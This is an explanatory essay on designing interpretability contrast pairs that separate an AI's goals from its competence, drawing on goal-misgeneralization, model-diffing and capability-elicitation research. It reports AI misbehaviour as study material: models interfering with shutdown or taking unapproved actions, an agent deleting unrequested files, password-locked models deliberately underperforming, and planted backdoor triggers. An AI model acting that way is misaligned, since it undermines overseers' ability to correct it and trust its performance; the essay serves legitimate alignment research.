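# Choosing contrast pairs that isolate a goal difference from a competence difference

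## What a contrast pair is and what it is meant to isolate

A contrast pair is two models, two training checkpoints or two inputs that researchers compare by looking for differences in the internal activity each one produces. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use contrast pairs to look for many things, from the language of a text to a chatbot's readiness to refuse a request. A more ambitious use is to find out what a system is trying to do. Two systems with different goals usually differ in other ways too, such as skill, the topics in their training data or the length of their answers, and these differences also show up in the internal activity. In a good pair for studying goals, the goal differs and everything else, especially skill, stays the same.

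Take two game-playing agents in the same maze. Both dodge the same pits and need about the same time to get across. A coin lies down a side passage. One agent turns off to fetch it, and the other runs past it to the far wall. (Wall-seekers are not an invention: Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got one by training an agent on levels where the coin always sat at the right-hand end, and then moving the coin.)

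Suppose a researcher feeds both agents the same screens and compares their internal activity. Both networks have to spot pits and time jumps, so much of that activity should cancel, and what remains should relate to coins and walls. But if the coin-seeker is clumsy and falls into every third pit, the difference also contains whatever the better jumper computes about jumping, and the researcher can't tell from the difference alone which part is which. The cancelling also works only if both agents store the same information in the same way, which is plausible if they grew from one partly trained network and much less so if they were trained separately from scratch.

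### What researchers compare

The numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input are its activations. At any one layer they form a long list, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask for more than a correlation here: on their definition a feature has to predict the concept and also matter causally to how the model expresses it. The usual test of the causal half is steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations, or removes it, and watches whether the behaviour changes. A popular recipe for finding a direction to steer with is itself a contrast between inputs. The researcher averages the activations $h$ over examples of a preferred behaviour and over examples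 of an unpreferred one, and subtracts:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{preferred}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{unpreferred}]$$

How well the two sets of examples match determines whether $v$ represents the behaviour or something that happened to accompany it.

Other comparisons are between models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset) or two checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different points during training). Model diffing means finding out how two models differ, here mainly by comparing their internals. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), it is attractive because researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for, as they do when they write a behavioural test. But Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which describes features that one released model has and another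 lacks, says the method cannot determine whether those features came from deliberate training or from some accident of the data. This problem is worse for someone looking for goals, since a feature may reflect a goal, a skill or just a subject that appeared more often in one model's training data.

### Goal and competence

A system's goal, as used here, is the outcome its behaviour is organised to bring about. An experimenter can test for it by observing which outcome the system chooses when several are within its reach. The outcomes must be within reach because an agent that cannot get down the side passage gives no evidence about whether it is after the coin. Competence, or capability, is what a system can do when it tries.

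Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a practical version of the same split. A model is capable of a task if prompting or a little fine-tuning can get it to do the task well quickly, compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the task corresponding to that goal well without any tuning. They call the definition of capability provisional, and they do not require the model to represent its goal internally. This is a problem for comparing activations, because two agents can differ in goal under this definition without there being any "goal direction" to find.

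Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. A coin-seeker and a wall-seeker behave identically while the coin sits against the far wall, so the test has to separate the coin from the wall. Even then, reaching an outcome is weak evidence of aiming at it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50%.

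Competence is also hard to infer from a score. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found that most of the language models they tested could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. The models had the skill but failed to use it. Everitt and colleagues therefore test the subtasks separately, work out what a model would achieve if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with what it does achieve. Behaviour alone does not always determine what a system's goal is and how skilled it is at pursuing it, a limit that a theorem about planners and rewards makes exact. Testing skill separately at least rules out the crudest mistakes.

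Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot just as ably through the obstacles, collecting penalties as it went, which is a failure of goal. When the experimenters instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. Comparing activations between normal play and either failure would show a difference.

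Crossing the two properties gives four sorts of pair.

| | Same competence | Different competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Same goal** | Two equally skilled coin-seekers | Two coin-seekers, one of which keeps falling into pits |
| **Different goal** | A coin-seeker and a wall-seeker that cross the maze equally well | A skilled wall-seeker and a coin-seeker that keeps falling into pits |

Comparing two equally skilled coin-seekers is a useful null test, because any "goal difference" that a method finds between them is an artefact. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a diffing method biased towards small changes, includes a similar check. On a pair with no meaningful fine-tuning difference, no feature stood out as strongly as in genuine cases, and steering did not confirm any. If one coin-seeker is clumsy, the comparison gives information about jumping skill, but a researcher who doesn't know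 the agents' goals could easily mistake the result for a goal difference.

Contrast pairs often differ in both goal and competence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight language models on thirteen datasets that induce emergent misalignment, the effect in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Ministral-3-14B showed the largest rise in misaligned behaviour and also lost 6.67 percentage points on capability benchmarks. Domingues and colleagues accept that part of its misalignment score may come from the lost capability. Capability loss can't fully explain the score, since Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and misbehaved far less. But a comparison of Ministral's activations before and after fine-tuning would still reflect both changes.

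That leaves the coin-seeker and wall-seeker of equal skill as the only pair in the table where the goal differs and competence does not. But equal skill has to mean more than equal crossing times. The coin-seeker must be able to recognise a coin, while the wall-seeker may never have learned to. In that case, a coin feature found in only one of the networks would reflect a difference in the ability to recognise coins, not a difference in goals. The test from Shah and colleagues helps here, by briefly rewarding the wall-seeker for coins and measuring how fast it learns to collect them. Some cases remain unclear even so. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports an interviewee's view that it is a matter of judgment whether a language model's falsehoods come from a badly specified goal or from a lack of capability.

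### Subtracting a control

Researchers rarely get a pair of equally skilled agents, but they can estimate the unwanted part of the difference between two agents and subtract it. The nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders timed people making a simple response and people choosing between responses, and took the extra time as the duration of the choice. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, credit him with the first use of subtraction on mental processes.

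For networks the reasoning goes as follows. Let A be a base model and B a model fine-tuned from it, and average the difference in their activations over the same inputs. Suppose it splits into parts:

$$B - A = g + c + o$$

Here $g$ comes from the change in goal, $c$ from the change in competence, and $o$ from everything else, such as the topic of the training data, the format of the answers, and drift. Drift is the tendency of features to change direction during training. Barez and colleagues point out that current diffing methods cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated. The equation is an aid to thinking, and a real network may not split up this way.

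A confound is anything besides the goal that differs between the members of a pair and could explain the internal difference, so $c$ and $o$ are both confounds. A matched control is another model or input that has these unwanted differences but not the difference in goal. If $C$ is a matched control, then $C - A = c + o$, and subtracting this from the pair's internal difference leaves $g$.

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions, with answers that promote one company's products. The average activation along some direction, measured on a fixed set of test prompts, rises from 20 in the base model to 32 in the fine-tuned model. Suppose 2 of those 12 points come from the new goal of selling, 3 from a change in competence, 6 from the medical subject matter and 1 from drift. The engineer can measure only the total, so they fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the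 same questions with plain answers. Its activation rises by 10, to 30. Subtracting that from the first model's rise of 12 leaves 2, the part due to the goal.

The base model cancels out of this calculation, since $(B - A) - (C - A) = B - C$. Subtracting a control therefore amounts to choosing a better contrast pair, the two fine-tuned models. The base is still worth keeping, because without it nobody can tell which of the two fine-tuned models changed from the base.

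Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how a comparison without a control can mislead. They planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger in the prompt, and trained a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the changed weights for the trigger, and it seemed to succeed when the fine-tuned model was compared only with the base model. But the trigger ranked just as high in the control, which had no backdoor, so the method had detected what the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise in its prompts. Domingues and colleagues built similar controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, using the same prompts, settings and random seed but benign answers, and misaligned behaviour barely rose in the controls. The controls' activations may still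 have changed considerably, since a model can learn a lot about medicine without behaving any worse.

A control can fail if it is poorly matched. If the plain-answer model in the example had changed in competence by only 1 instead of 3, its activation would have been 28, the subtraction would have given 4, and half of that apparent goal difference would have been competence. The remedy is to measure competence in both fine-tuned models instead of assuming that it matches. *An information theory account of cognitive control* describes a similar problem in brain imaging, where a difference in activity between two tasks may reflect a heavier computational load instead of the process under study.

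Interaction is harder to deal with, because it can spoil the result even when the control matches perfectly. Suppose that learning to sell also changes how the model represents medicine, so that drug names now set off the sales pitch. Then the parts no longer add up. Seeing this takes two more fine-tuned models, trained on household questions, one with plain answers and one with answers that push the same company's goods:

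| Training questions | Plain answers | Answers that sell |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 24 | 26 |
| Medical | 30 | 36 |

On household questions, selling adds 2. If the effects of goal and topic simply added, selling would also add 2 on medical questions, giving 32, but it adds 6. The extra 4 comes from the combination of goal and topic, and a researcher with only the medical models would attribute all 6 to the goal. Conversely, if the last number had been 30, the medical comparison would have shown no effect of the goal.

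Neuroscientists debated this problem decades ago. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) criticises pure insertion, the assumption that adding a mental component to a task leaves the others unchanged. It recommends factorial designs, which vary the components in every combination, as the four fine-tuned models do here. Its experiment found a brain region whose response to recognising an object changed strongly when people also retrieved the object's name, although name retrieval by itself did not activate the region. Subtraction on name retrieval alone would have missed the region's role in naming. Because neural networks are so nonlinear, there is no obvious reason to expect pure insertion to hold any better for them.

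*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025), a primer on a brain-imaging technique, advises against using rest as a control because a resting person is always thinking about something. It also stresses that no general control works for every experiment. A base model is a bit like rest. It is convenient and always available, but it differs from the fine-tuned model in everything that fine-tuning changed.

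### Models, checkpoints and inputs

A contrast pair can be two models, two checkpoints from a single training run, or two inputs to one network, and each kind leaves different things for the researcher to control for. Two models can be given the same inputs, and if both were trained from one base model, they also share its architecture and starting weights. Two checkpoints given the same inputs share an architecture and a random starting point, but they differ in how much training they have had and so usually in competence. Two inputs to one network are processed with the same weights, so what the network has learned is the same for both, though one input may still be harder than the other.

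## Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill: theory and behavioural tests

A researcher has to check that the members of any contrast pair differ in goal and match in competence, but observing their behaviour may not settle this. Suppose a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. It may have been pursuing something its user didn't want, or it may have misread the instructions or lost track of them partway through the job. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents with AI agents, discusses this case and calls the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". Its classifier is instructed to assume a mundane error when uncertain. That rule makes sense for counting incidents, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs a pair that differs in goal, because it attributes every doubtful case to lack of skill.

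The harm a system does also doesn't show whether it has a wrong goal or lacks skill. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that an aligned system can do harm by accident and that a misaligned one can fail to do any.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not determine its goal. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human.

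Their set-up has three parts. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it could be in. A reward function $R$ assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and plays the role of the goal. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

A perfect planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, and a flawed one returns a worse policy. The planner therefore contains the agent's competence, along with its habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and wants to recover the reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly in every state, so further observation wouldn't help.

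Theorem 1 states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ exists with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Using an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a helper adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

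A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy for cheats of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. The main result of the paper is that the remedy fails. It starts from three "degenerate" decompositions (Lemma 6), each of which reproduces the policy exactly:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless. The agent wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
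- $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward is 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for every other action, and the greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent is perfectly rational, and what it wants is to do exactly what it does.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The reward is −1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The agent hates everything it does and gets it wrong every time.

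Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. If a decomposition fits the behaviour, applying its planner to its reward gives $\pi$. That step adds hardly any code, so no compatible decomposition can be much simpler than $\pi$. But each degenerate decomposition takes only a few instructions to build from $\pi$, such as "give 1 to the action the policy takes". The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest compatible decomposition (Proposition 7).

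A sensible account of a person is probably longer. It has to encode, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what this person will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and leave it as a conjecture, but Proposition 8 doesn't depend on it. If a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of the reward before planning. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent's goal from its exact opposite. This holds in any ordinary programming language, though one could avoid it by inventing a language in which the sensible pair is a single character.

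### A one-step example

An agent reaches a fork with a coin to the left and the wall to the right, and goes left. The three decompositions explain this as follows.

| Explanation | Reward for coin | Reward for wall | Planner | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and is skilled | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Coin |
| Wants the wall and always errs | 0 | 1 | Takes the lower reward | Coin |
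| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes to coins out of habit | Coin |

Swapping the coin and the wall doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill, and neither would a thousand more forks, because an agent that seeks the coin but always errs makes the same choices as one that seeks the wall and never errs. This is a different problem from the ambiguity that arose when the coin always sat at the far wall, which was resolved by moving the coin.

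Real agents are noisier, and a common assumption is that they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In the example, that gives

$$P(\text{coin}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(\text{coin}) - R(\text{wall})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the agent gets what it prefers. Say it takes the coin 73% of the time. Then $\beta = 1$ with a reward gap of 1 fits. So does $\beta = 0.5$ with a gap of 2, a stronger preference in a sloppier agent. And so does $\beta = -1$ with a gap of −1, the agent that wants the wall and tends to miss it. Only the product of skill and preference shows up in the choices.

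The data don't rule out the agent that wants the wall and always errs. People reject that explanation because of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

### What internals add, and what a pair adds

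An interpretability researcher has more evidence than the observer in the theorem, because two networks can produce identical behaviour through different computations. Suppose two networks behave identically at the fork, and both compute a number for the coin and a number for the wall, but one goes to whichever has the larger number and the other to whichever has the smaller. The researcher can tell them apart by steering, since raising the coin number makes the first network more likely to take the coin and the second less likely. Watching the unmodified networks would not have shown this difference.

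A researcher could read the second network's numbers as rewards and conclude that its goal is to reach the wall. The researcher could just as well read them as penalties, in which case the network is a sensible coin-seeker that avoids them. The weights don't determine which reading is right. The ambiguity about planner and reward now applies to the network's internals, so calling an internal difference a difference in goals still requires an assumption.

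Internal evidence can narrow down why an agent failed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that capability confounds behavioural measures of goals, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to do the task. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based mazes and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information off its activations. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If such an agent walks to the wrong square and its internal map puts the target there, it has mistaken where the target is. If the map has the target in the right place, that explanation is ruled out, though bad planning remains possible.

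A well-chosen contrast pair adds the assumption that both members share a planner. Their policies are then $\pi_1 = p(R_1)$ and $\pi_2 = p(R_2)$, where $p$ is the planner and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward functions. A planner returns one policy for each reward function, so if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ differ, $R_1$ and $R_2$ must differ too, however good or bad the planner is. This also rules out the explanation that neither agent wants anything, because a planner that ignores the reward can't return two different policies. In the noisy version of the fork, if one agent takes the coin 73% of the time, the other takes it 27% of the time and both have the same $\beta$, then their preferences are equally strong but opposite.

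The shared planner doesn't reveal which agent wants the coin. Flip the sign of the planner and of both rewards, and the behaviour stays the same. Naming the coin-seeker therefore takes the further assumption that the planner isn't systematically perverse, which is easy to grant for two agents that cross mazes well. The assumption of a shared planner is the riskier one, and it deserves suspicion in several situations:

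- The members come from separate training runs, or from the same run at very different stages, so they may have acquired different skills.
- Fine-tuning has damaged or improved one member's abilities along with changing its aims.
- The members are one network with two prompts, and a prompt changes how hard the model works. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", and its block-building got worse.
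- Each goal has trained its own skills, as with a wall-seeker that never learned to recognise coins.

A researcher also can't tell from the two agents' ordinary behaviour whether they share a planner, because one always pursues coins and the other walls, so they never apply their planners to the same reward. To compare the planners, the researcher has to give both agents the same goal and observe how each pursues it.

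### Could the model have achieved the intended goal?

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues contains a requirement of this kind. They start from a general fact about learning. Two settings of a network's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can score equally well on the training data and still behave differently in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization then needs three things to be true in the new situation:

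1. The model's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues added the first condition. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the wall-seeking agent, had required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Under that definition, an agent that chases walls because it can't see coins would count as having the wrong goal.

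One of their examples meets the first condition beyond reasonable doubt. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. They then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, and it asked what 6 was. When they told it that 6 was 6, it answered 8. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before it could answer.

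Another of their agents is harder to classify. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. Once it had learned to chop well, it felled nearly all of them, and it took a long time to learn restraint. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, but under their definition, a capable agent should learn the intended behaviour quickly, and this one was slow. It may have been slow only because a world without trees offers almost nothing to learn from, but the definition still needs a standard for what counts as "quickly".

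Their definition uses learning from scratch as the baseline, so a fresh network should train on the same levels as the copy of the wall-seeker that is training on coins. If the wall-seeker needs 50 attempts and the fresh network needs 5,000, the wall-seeker already had most of the skill. If the wall-seeker needs 4,000, it lacked most of the skill, and the pair differs in competence.

### Measuring performance against ability

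Everitt and colleagues turn their comparison of actual with possible performance into a single number, which they call goal-directedness:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{ceiling}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $V$ is the model's average total reward, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for an agent that acts at random, and $V_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the highest average that any policy with the model's abilities could reach. A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities permit, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

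In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a tower from two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose two models both average 16 cm. Their accuracy on a task that only involves measuring suggests that the first could have averaged 17 cm, while the second, which measures badly, could have managed only 16 cm. The first model didn't use all its skill, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5, while the second's is (16 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 1.

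Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's ceiling by simulating an agent that makes errors of the same size as the model's in the separate measuring test, then stacks the two blocks that look tallest. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of their ceilings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. Prompting the model to "really go for it" improved performance, but it remained well below the ceiling.

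The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But the calculation assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small subtasks. If it doesn't, the estimated ceiling is too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. A low score also doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training for short or prompt answers could conflict with careful measuring, in which case the shortfall would come from a competing goal.

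### Modelling propensities separately

Work from 2026 goes further and gives tendencies a measurement scale of their own. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, begin with a standard model from educational testing, in which a test taker with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

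where $a$ sets how sharply success depends on ability. More ability always helps. Propensities, meaning systematic tendencies such as avoiding risk, don't work like that, because one can have too much as well as too little. So they give each item a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and multiply two curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's position on the propensity scale, and $A$ scales the peak up to 1. The final version of the formula also sharpens the curve for narrow bands. The probability is highest in the middle of the band and about one half at its edges. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, too much of the propensity never lowers the probability, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

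In one example, a model has to pick the pot with more money but may also have a preference for red. The red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. We can therefore estimate the strength of a model's preference from which items it gets wrong.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their test questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. They then used system prompts to push twelve language models towards seven levels of each of four tendencies. In most cases the measured tendency closely matched the prompted level, with correlations of 0.9 or more. But the model they call Nemo barely responded to prompts about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12, and Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side about answering beyond its knowledge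 even when prompted to overreach. Even with easy questions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't tell whether Llama 3.2 was resisting the prompts or wasn't capable enough to follow them.

The separate propensity scale helped slightly in predicting which questions a model would get right. Across six existing benchmarks, classifiers given propensity information as well as capability information predicted better on a benchmark they had not seen, by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten of the twelve models showed this gain. When the classifiers had seen questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. These effects are small, and ability probably matters far more than propensity on these tasks. The study's design is more useful for choosing contrast pairs, because it uses easy items to measure goals and hard items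 to measure skill.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, measures how a model's behaviour changes when one feature of its situation changes, instead of relying on absolute rates of behaviour. If one model interferes with shutdown procedures less often than another, it may care less about its own survival, or it may just be more reluctant to meddle with processes that people have set up. The rates don't distinguish these explanations. A better test compares how often a model interferes when interference would work with how often it interferes when doing so would be pointless.

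They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, varied 12 features independently, and fitted

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $P$ is the probability of the unapproved action and each $c_i$ measures the effect of feature $F_i$. When they pool models, every combination of model and scenario gets its own $b$. A model's general readiness or ability to do the thing therefore goes mostly into $b$, and the $c_i$ pick up its responses to change. The logarithm of the odds also treats rare behaviour sensibly. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, while a rise from 50% to 54% barely moves them.

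Across 628,653 samples from 23 models, stating a goal in the prompt or creating a conflict between the model's goal and people's had large effects. When either had a clear effect in a single model and scenario, it increased unapproved actions 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but they concede that this cue was subtler than the others and that they don't know what the models believed about it. A model that overlooks the cue behaves like a model that doesn't care, so competence can affect the $c_i$ as well. Partly for this reason, they consider comparisons between models of unequal capability especially shaky.

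In *ConflictBench* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between an AI agent's interests and people's, a judge reads the agent's written reasoning and classifies each failed task as a lack of capability or a failure of values. This works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drove the behaviour. Even honest reasoning can be hard to classify. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, recent Claude models almost never failed to send a requested email unless there was a goal conflict. That pattern suggests a wrong goal, but many of the models had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

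### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Another way to sort failures is to run the same task many times and see whether they are always the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, its tendency to miss the target in the same way, and variance, its scatter from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

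One study associates errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and errors dominated by variance with something more like industrial accidents. Most of its experiments used at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models were no more consistent and perhaps less so, though that trend was noisy.

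This is a good reason not to rely on a single run when choosing contrast pairs, especially on long tasks. Consistency alone is weaker evidence of a goal than the association suggests. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times has high bias and no variance, but it is most likely mistaken about chemistry. The agent whose goal is the wall and that always errs is also perfectly consistent. The measure also has to capture differences between failures. If an agent never reaches the coin, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0 shows no variance, even if the agent ended up somewhere different every time.

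### Why equal scores don't prove equal competence

Most researchers would match two models on competence by benchmark score, but equal scores don't show that the models have equal skills. If both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common, so their skills could be quite different. With only 100 questions, identical scores are also compatible with a true gap of a dozen percentage points. A score also depends on both what a model can do and how much of that ability it uses, as the example of the two tower-builders showed.

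*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that supplies the skill itself, such as a dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count as reasonable. The gap between the two can be wide. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026), a small study with a single annotator, three chatbots produced no supernatural or unexplained solutions in 300 ordinary outputs, but gave examples of them in 80 to 87% of direct requests. A model may also underperform on purpose.

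Elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance by prompting or brief training) is therefore a stronger check than a benchmark score. But brief training might teach the skill instead of revealing it. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by building models whose hidden ability they knew in advance. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password.

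For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of the locked model's hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries so little information. Demonstrations from one domain usually restored performance in others too. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning on answers marked right or wrong still worked in many cases, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, as in mathematics.

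Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked model above Llama 7B's own level but often left it far below its performance with the password. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked during fine-tuning. Natural gaps between ability and performance may be even harder to close, since a password is an unusually simple cause of underperformance. So if two models reach the same level after the same brief training, that is good evidence that both had the skill or could easily learn it. If they don't, the weaker one may lack the skill, or the training may have been too weak to elicit it.

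Greenblatt and colleagues also define capability more narrowly than Shah and colleagues. If no prompt brings out a skill but ten demonstrations do, Shah and colleagues count it as a capability, while Greenblatt and colleagues wouldn't say that the model possesses it. The broader definition is safer for matching a pair, because a skill that a short training run can bring out probably already has some trace in the activations.

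### Checks before looking inside

A pair of models or checkpoints should pass the following checks before anyone compares their activations. A pair of inputs to one network needs similar checks, applied to the prompts instead of the training.

1. Offer both outcomes at equal cost and count the choices. Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes to the target, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. Their agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, where an agent with no interest in keys should split about evenly if nothing else sets the routes apart. It also reached the target slightly less often than in the same mazes without the key. The members of a pair should differ clearly on a test like this, and the test should be easy enough that neither fails for lack of skill.

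2. Repeat each run, and record which outcome the agent reached, not just whether it succeeded. Then move the outcome, or make it unattainable. A difference in goals should follow the outcome around, while a habit of turning left will stay where it was.

3. Measure separately every skill that either goal calls for, on items hard enough that both members sometimes fail. This includes the skills that only one goal exercises, such as recognising coins. Experimenters working with maze agents plot preference and skill separately for much the same reason, and mazes of equal difficulty keep the comparison fair. The researcher should also decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as a match, since failing to find a difference in a small sample proves little.

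4. Give both members the same goal. Prompt them for it or train them on the same few demonstrations, and compare how fast they improve with how fast a network without the skill does. Use copies for this, because the training may erase the very difference in goals that the pair is meant to show. This is the most direct test of whether the members share a planner.

5. Confirm everything on fresh cases. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the trap. A researcher adjusts a scenario that threatens the model with replacement until the model finally misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the misbehaviour drop. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researcher had stopped adjusting at an unusually bad result. They reduced the problem by trying out each adjustment on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenario. Someone who has searched through many candidate pairs for one with a striking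 difference in goals and no difference in skill has the same problem twice over, since chance can exaggerate the one and hide the other.

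## Experiments with game-playing agents that share skills and differ in goals

Small game-playing agents are the easiest systems to check this way, because a researcher can train hundreds of them and test each one thousands of times. Most of this work builds on the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. During training, they made two possible goals coincide, so that an agent pursuing either one earned a high reward. At test time, they separated the goals and observed which one the agent pursued. They ran four such experiments in games adapted from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically.

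| Game | What went together in training | What changed at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end of the level | The coin moved to a random reachable spot | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese and the top right corner | The cheese moved to a random spot | Went to the corner |
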